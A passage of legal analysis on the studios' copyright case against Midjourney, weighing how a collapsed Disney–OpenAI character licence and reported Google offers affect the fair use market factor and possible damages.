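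OpenAI gave its own business reasons for closing Sora, and nothing public suggests that it dropped Disney's characters because people could get them from Midjourney. Midjourney can also argue that the deal is weak evidence that AI companies will pay for characters, since Disney would have received no cash fee and was going to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

Midjourney could also cite *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, the image search case. Perfect 10 had licensed a company to sell small versions of its photographs for mobile phones, and it argued that Google's thumbnails would replace them. The Ninth Circuit called that harm hypothetical because the trial judge had not found that anyone had downloaded the thumbnails to a phone. The studios are better placed on that point, because the sampling of Midjourney's records should show how many pictures of their characters subscribers have made. They would still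 have to show that those pictures replace something people would otherwise buy.

There could have been a licensing market even though the deal ended. The fourth fair use factor covers potential markets, and two large companies had chosen characters, set a three-year term and planned how to show the videos. OpenAI's departure removed one possible buyer, but Google's reported offers six months later suggest that there are others. If Google had lost interest too, the collapse would hurt the argument for a market much more.

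Midjourney could also point to the timing of the licence, which Disney announced six months after suing. A reader commenting on the blog post *Disney vs. Google and OpenAI* (2025) wondered whether the deal was partly an attempt to establish a market for use in litigation. No evidence has emerged that it was, and the planned investment of $1 billion would be a lot to spend for that purpose. Midjourney could argue more simply that it trained most of its models before Disney had offered such a licence to anyone. That may help it defend the training, but it is a weak defence of the outputs, because Midjourney was still selling pictures of the characters after the announcement.

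The collapse hurts Disney's case more than Universal's or Warner Bros. Discovery's, since neither studio had announced a comparable character licence. They have to rely on the older merchandise business and the offers from Google.

### What the deals could add to damages

If the studios prove infringement, the circularity objection no longer applies, because Midjourney will already have lost its argument that it owed no fee. The studios could then ask for the licence fee that a willing buyer and seller would have agreed, as part of their actual losses. Google's reported price for a single character, about $40 million, is more than the $29.85 million maximum in statutory damages for all 199 works on Disney and Universal's lists.

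A jury would need better evidence than a newspaper's estimate. In *Oracle v. SAP* (2014), the Ninth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that a jury's $1.3 billion award for a licence SAP never bought was too speculative, because Oracle had no comparable licences to measure it against. Google is also a much larger customer than Midjourney, whose reported 2024 revenue would not have paid for eight characters at that price.

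The OpenAI agreement, otherwise a natural comparison, does not set a clear price for the characters. The warrants were part of a package that included Disney's investment and its purchases of OpenAI's software, so the parties would have to work out how much of the warrants' value was payment for the characters. A signed agreement with Google that set a separate fee for each character and did not waive past claims would be far more useful to the studios.
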